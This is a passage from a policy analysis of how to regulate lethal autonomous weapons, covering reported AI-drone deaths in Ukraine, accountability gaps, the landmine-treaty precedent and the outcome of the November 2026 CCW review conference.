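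The drones sent back no video. Piloted drones later found a couple of dead Russian soldiers, and the company inferred that the quadcopters had killed them. The account therefore depends on the manufacturer, and ntv's *KI soll erstmals eigenständig Soldaten getötet haben* (2026) presents it as the manufacturer's claim. If the account is accurate, Kayser's treaty would clearly prohibit such a weapon, because it attacked people and its user could not know what else it might attack. AIV and CAVV would also have been too optimistic in 2015, when they expected autonomous weapons to remain under meaningful human control for at least ten years.

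The evidence for the second incident is better. On 6 July 2026 a small Russian drone hit a wall near a petrol station in Zaporizhzhia, and three civilians died. The Insider's *Ukraine documents first civilian deaths caused by an experimental Russian AI-controlled drone* (2026), citing a New York Times investigation, reports that Ukrainian officials and specialists examined the wreckage. They believe the Russian military programmed the drone to fly to the petrol station, where software would recognise propane tanks and steer into one without a pilot. Digi.no's *Russland tester fullstendig KI-styrte angrepsdroner, mener Ukraina* reports that Kateryna Bondar, a researcher at a Washington think tank, said the Nvidia chips in the drone were the best evidence that Russia was experimenting with AI. The hardware is well documented, but the conclusion about who or what chose the final target comes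 mainly from one side in the war.

*Fully autonomous Russian drone kills three Ukrainians* (Ruberry, 2026) describes a weapon that may not be fully autonomous in Kayser's sense. People apparently chose the place and the type of target, and the civilians died because the drone crashed on its way there, not because its software selected them. The case is more relevant to Kayser's proposed duties, such as reliability and limits on where a weapon operates, than to either ban. The attack might also be illegal under existing law, since a petrol station in a city is normally a civilian object.

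Ruberry reports that Nvidia's minicomputer is not on sale in Russia but is available through resale markets, which supports the advisers' earlier point that the components are hard to control. Investigators could at least examine the wreckage after an attack, which might reveal some treaty violations. But a recovered chip may not show what limits the operators set, and Kayser's test depends on those limits. The Ukrainian cases make rules more urgent, as Kayser would say. They also support Boswijk's fear, because Russia, which opposes new prohibitions, appears to be testing the weapons already.

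### Accountability without control

Castellanos-Jankiewicz (2026), in *AI Is Killing Autonomously. Time for New Rules*, used both incidents to criticise rules that centre on human control. The article appeared on 13 November, shortly before the CCW's review conference, and directly criticised the latest report by the Group of Governmental Experts, which covers human control before and during an attack. Once jamming has cut the link to a drone, however, only what people did before the launch remains relevant to liability. The operators in Zaporizhzhia had selected a category of target, but nobody had selected the individual victims.

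Castellanos-Jankiewicz argues that this makes it hard to hold anyone accountable. International criminal law requires intent connected to a specific attack, so prosecution is unlikely if a weapon kills unforeseeably while nobody can observe it. The experts' text also assigned no responsibility to the companies that build such systems. Castellanos-Jankiewicz wants a treaty with enforceable obligations for states that use unpredictable weapons, and liability for the manufacturers.

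The Dutch advisers answered in 2015 that a commander who takes such a risk is already liable. This is a good argument that an attack was unlawful, but it may not be enough to convict the commander of a war crime if the prosecution must prove intent.

The criticism applies in part to Kayser's proposal. If uncontrollable weapons were banned, a state would breach the ban by using one, whatever the weapon hit. But Kayser relies on meaningful human control to ensure that some person is accountable, and a state that ignored the ban would be using weapons without that control. PAX wrote in 2021 that a treaty should make legal responsibility explicit, but the outline Kayser published in 2023 has no specific provision on liability. In a 2019 op-ed, Kayser and Beck asked companies for public commitments and contract clauses, which are much weaker than legal liability.

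In 2022, AIV and CAVV suggested strict state responsibility as a partial remedy. A state would be responsible for the damage its weapon caused even if it had taken all proper precautions. The cabinet replied that international law does not currently include such a rule, and said it would explore the possibilities. Strict responsibility would allow victims to bring a claim without proving what anyone intended, but it would not punish an individual commander or a manufacturer.

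## Whether to stay with consensus talks or make a treaty without the major powers

In its 2021 brief, PAX was willing to wait for the CCW's review conference at the end of that year, which was due to decide on parts of a framework for autonomous weapons. If the conference failed or produced an inadequate result, PAX wanted the Netherlands and like-minded states to start another process, outside the CCW if necessary. The conference did not open treaty negotiations.

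In 2023 Kayser wrote that after nine years of debate it was time to look for another forum, elsewhere in the UN or in a stand-alone process. Near the end of the same article Kayser was less firm, preferring to involve as many states as possible but asking states to consider alternatives if that meant no treaty or a very weak one.

### The argument for leaving

Kayser's argument starts from the consensus rule, which lets a small minority obstruct what most states want. PAX named Russia and the United States as powers that had slowed or blocked concrete steps. It also said that most states accepted the term "meaningful human control", but a few used the rule to have it watered down to "human-machine interaction". Agreement reached this way is also fragile, because the GGE on LAWS worked on the understanding that nothing had consensus until everything did, so a state could reopen any clause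 until the last day. Løvold (2026), in *AI weapons treaty talks to conclude by 2028, CCW committee chair proposes*, points out that the CCW's last new protocol, on explosive remnants of war, dates from 2003.

Kayser argues that a strict rule backed by most states is better for security than no new rule. He thinks states that want a high standard should take the lead, because others often join later and a treaty also influences states that never join.

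It is easy to argue that a strict rule without the major powers is better than no rule, but harder to show that it is better than a weak rule that includes them. If a handful of countries build most autonomous weapons, modest limits that they followed might protect more people than strict limits on states that own few. Kayser's case therefore depends heavily on the claim that a treaty would influence countries that don't join it, and the main evidence for that claim is the history of landmines and cluster munitions.

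### How states banned landmines and cluster munitions

In May 1996 the CCW's members agreed to restrict anti-personnel mines but not to ban them. That October Canada's foreign minister, Lloyd Axworthy, invited governments that wanted a ban to return to Ottawa by the end of 1997 to sign one. Austria drafted a text, and states negotiated it in Oslo under rules that allowed decisions by a two-thirds vote. The United States asked for exceptions, including one for Korea, and refused to sign when it did not get them. In December 1997, 122 states signed the treaty, which later had more than 160 members.

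Norway did much the same for cluster munitions after a CCW review conference in 2006 failed to open negotiations on a ban. It gathered willing states in Oslo in early 2007, and 107 states adopted a treaty in Dublin in May 2008. Meanwhile the CCW worked on a weaker protocol, with American support, that would have banned cluster munitions made before 1980. In 2011 about 50 states used the consensus rule to block it, many because they thought it would legitimise newer munitions. They had in effect faced Kayser's choice between a strict rule for some states and a weak rule for all.

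So a leading group did set a high standard and others joined, but the United States, Russia and China stayed out of both treaties. The claim about influence has some support, since the United States used almost no anti-personnel mines in the three decades after the 1991 Gulf War. But it had its own reasons for that, and it is hard to say how much the treaty contributed.

PAX's *The law of war under pressure* reports that five EU countries are abandoning the landmine treaty because of the threat from Russia, and that Lithuania left the cluster munition treaty in 2025. It also reports that the United States supplies cluster munitions to Ukraine and that Russia uses them on a large scale. PAX considers this a reason to defend the treaties more consistently. The departures are a bigger problem for Kayser's argument than the absence of the great powers. These countries had accepted the rule and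 gave it up when they decided they needed the weapon, and a treaty on autonomous weapons would face the same pressure from the start.

Mines are also easier to ban than software. An army can count its mines and destroy them, and the landmine treaty gave its members four years to do so. An army can't eliminate a software function in the same way, because an update can restore it. Campaigners against mines could also show governments the victims, while few victims of autonomous weapons have been documented so far.

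Stigma works best when the rule is simple. Campaigners can shame a government for using landmines, but it is much harder to shame one for letting a munition search for 30 minutes when 10 would have been safer. The precedents therefore fit Kayser's proposed ban on targeting people fairly well, but fit the positive obligations rather badly.

### Whether enough states want a treaty

Kayser's main evidence that a treaty was feasible was a joint statement by 70 states at the General Assembly in October 2022. They said that autonomy in weapons raised serious humanitarian, legal, security, technological and ethical concerns. They also recognised the importance of a framework regulating such weapons "where appropriate and necessary", including through "internationally agreed rules and limits". The 70 states included the United States, Austria, Brazil, Germany and Japan.

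This evidence is weaker than Kayser suggests. The statement did not mention a binding treaty, so a state could sign it and still believe that regulation was rarely necessary or that the agreed rules should be voluntary. At least two of the signatories later took roughly that view. *自律型兵器、法的拘束力ある規制の交渉入りに合意できず 28年までルールの文書づくり続く* (2026), a Japanese news report from 日本時事新聞, reports that Japan said in 2024 that it wanted effective rules, not legally binding ones. It also describes a November 2026 working paper in which the United States argued that nobody had shown a need for new legal limits. Kayser also cited a 2022 Human Rights Council resolution, but that resolution asked for a study.

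Better evidence has appeared since. Schwarz and Dorsey, writing in Asia Times in September 2026, saw political momentum in a General Assembly resolution that 156 states had supported in November 2025. The wording they quote "draws attention to the serious challenges and concerns" that the weapons raise, but does not promise negotiations. According to WILPF, a women's peace organisation, the number of states ready to negotiate from the experts' draft rose from over 40 to over 70 in one week in March 2026, after a group of African states joined the call. By August, the Stop Killer Robots campaign counted 130 countries in favour of a binding instrument (*Taking the next step, protecting humanity*, 2026).

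On 29 October 2026 the General Assembly's First Committee, which deals with disarmament, adopted a resolution with a more specific request, calling on the CCW to "advance to negotiations on an instrument" on lethal autonomous weapons. 163 states voted in favour and nine abstained, including China. The United States, Russia, Israel, North Korea and Belarus voted against. Kayser was right that a large majority wanted to move forward, but "an instrument" can be non-binding, and the majority addressed its request to the CCW, the forum Kayser wanted to leave.

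### The case for staying

The CCW has 128 members, including the United States, Russia and China, so rules made there are more likely to apply to the armies most likely to use autonomous weapons. Japan made this argument in 2024, saying that it was important for states with advanced technology to take part and that rules made by agreement were more likely to work.

However, a CCW protocol binds only the states that join it, so the major powers can take part in the talks without being bound by the result. In May 2026, the protocol on blinding lasers had 111 parties, fewer than the convention itself. Under the consensus rule, a government can also weaken a text for everyone and then decline to join it.

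In *A false choice risks undermining action on autonomous weapons* (2026), Alexander Blanchard, a researcher at the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute, argues more generally against treating a treaty as the only result worth having. He says a "ban or bust" mentality has narrowed the debate. In research with a colleague, he found that policymakers were weighing many options. They differed over how restrictive the rules should be, whether they should cover human rights and security as well as humanitarian harm, and whether to use treaties, political commitments or continued dialogue.

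Some policymakers feared a modest agreement would prevent a stronger one. Others thought declarations or guidance could change behaviour, build a shared understanding and prepare for later law. Blanchard suggests states may agree on more than they realise, but admits that the wider range of views could make agreement harder.

Kayser's proposal would allow many autonomous weapons under rules, so the "ban or bust" label does not fit it neatly. Kayser and Blanchard differ over what a weak agreement is worth. Blanchard can point to the guiding principles states agreed on in 2019, including that the law of armed conflict applies and that people remain responsible for decisions to use these weapons. Blanchard can also point to the report that experts adopted by consensus in September 2026, with the United States and Russia taking part. It kept limits on targets, time and area much like those in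 the earlier draft. According to 日本時事新聞, the report also says armies should operate the weapons under a responsible human chain of command, and guard against biased data and against people trusting the machine too readily.

That is an achievement for a group in which anyone could object. But the ICRC noted in a working paper that the experts had not agreed on the substance of any prohibitions or restrictions and had largely confirmed general principles of existing law.

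Softer agreements outside the CCW also have problems. In September 2024, 61 countries signed a non-binding "Blueprint for Action" on military AI at a summit in Seoul, according to a government letter to the Eerste Kamer, the Dutch senate. It covers explainability, traceability, reliability and human involvement. The United States supported it, but China did not. Robert in den Bosch, the Dutch diplomat who chaired the CCW experts, told ThePrint in March 2026 that agreeing even on non-binding elements was hard. He also expected states to miss the deadline that the UN secretary-general and the president of the ICRC had set for a treaty, the end of 2026.

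### The November 2026 review conference

The CCW's seventh review conference tested both views. Since 2024 the experts had been working under their first three-year mandate, which their chair outlined in the Government of the Netherlands' *IC LAWS UNGA Resolution 79/62*. They were supposed to finish before the end of 2025 if they could, but they needed until September 2026. The conference then had to decide what came next, and governments brought very different proposals to Geneva. The seven states in the table were Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama. Peru's ambassador, Elmer Schialer, made the compromise proposal as incoming chair of one of the conference's committees.

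| Proposal | Product | Deadline | Meeting days |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seven states | New protocol | Draft in 2027 | 25 in 2027 |
| Schialer | New protocol | Draft in 2028 | 15 a year |
| United States | Non-binding document | First version by end of 2029 | 10 a year |
| Adopted decision | Instrument, legal force undecided | Report in 2028 | 10 a year |

Stop Killer Robots reported in *98 States support a legally binding instrument on autonomous weapons* that 98 states had backed a binding instrument by the middle of the week. The most detailed account of what happened next is Magnus Løvold's *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* (2026). Løvold favours a treaty, and his account of the closed meetings relies partly on what delegates told him.

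Russia had already blocked the agenda on Monday. By Thursday evening, the operative parts of Schialer's proposal were all in square brackets, which mark disputed text. On Friday, states discussed a "framework protocol", then a protocol, then an instrument with binding and non-binding provisions "with the presumption of a protocol", and then the same instrument without that presumption. At about two in the morning on 21 November, the text on the screen was a mandate to "negotiate, by consensus, an instrument, including prohibitions and restrictions". Russia reportedly objected to "negotiate" and to "prohibitions and restrictions". By half past three, "elaborate" had replaced "negotiate", and "prohibitions and restrictions" was no longer in the text.

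The official final document, which the UN will issue as CCW/CONF.VII/11, does not name the states that objected. 日本時事新聞, working from the adopted version, reports that the experts must write an instrument, "without prejudging its nature", that explains how humanitarian law applies to autonomous weapons and how states should implement it. They will also consider whether that law needs codifying or developing. Their 2028 report will recommend a legal form, including whether states should adopt the text as a binding protocol. They must also agree on that recommendation by consensus.

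Ziegler (2026), in *Geneva talks on autonomous weapons end with minimal consensus*, reports that the Swiss foreign ministry called the outcome a "significant step forward". Switzerland chaired the conference, so it had an interest in presenting the outcome well, but there was some progress. The previous mandate covered only elements of an instrument, and the experts now have to write the instrument itself.

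Campaigners were far more critical. Nicole van Rooijen, executive director of Stop Killer Robots, said that delaying a binding instrument puts civilians at risk. Max Tegmark of the Future of Life Institute, which also campaigns for a treaty, blamed the consensus principle for an "empty agreement". Kayser does not appear to have commented publicly on the outcome.

Løvold had reported in October that Stop Killer Robots wanted states to reject any mandate that aimed at less than a protocol or left the outcome open, calling such a mandate "a meaningless waste of resources". The states that wanted a treaty could have followed that advice, since each of them also had a veto, but they accepted the text. Many of them may still value talks with Russia and the United States more than the coalition does, or they may have preferred a weak mandate to none.

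### Routes around the veto

The conference strongly supports Kayser's diagnosis. A clear majority wanted to negotiate a binding protocol, but a few states were able to remove the word "negotiate". The conference does not show that his remedy would work, because nobody tried it.

Stop Killer Robots has been less insistent than Kayser about changing forum. In its August brief, the coalition wrote that the exact route or forum was less important than starting negotiations, and it described an option within the CCW. Under Article 8 of the convention, any member can propose a new protocol in writing. If a majority agrees, currently at least 65 members, the UN secretary-general convenes a negotiating conference open to all states. With 98 supporters at the review conference, this threshold seems achievable. But the same article requires such a conference to adopt protocols "in the same manner as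 this Convention", which states adopted by consensus in 1980. A majority could therefore start negotiations, but a single state could still block the adoption of a protocol.

The UN General Assembly can decide by vote. In March 2013 Iran, North Korea and Syria blocked consensus on the Arms Trade Treaty at a UN conference, and the General Assembly adopted it by a large majority within a week. China abstained but joined in 2020, and Kayser would hope for the same from major powers that stay out of an autonomous weapons treaty at first. The 2017 treaty banning nuclear weapons is less encouraging. States negotiated it under the General Assembly and 122 voted for it, but no nuclear-armed state has joined.

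An autonomous weapons treaty would begin with less support from the major powers than the Arms Trade Treaty had, because the United States voted for that treaty and now votes against negotiations on these weapons. It is also unclear how many supporters would leave the CCW. In September 2025, Brazil said on behalf of 42 countries that they were ready to negotiate "within the CCW", according to Automated Decision Research. Kayser's plan depends on how many states would negotiate without the United States and Russia, and governments have not yet had to vote on whether to do so.
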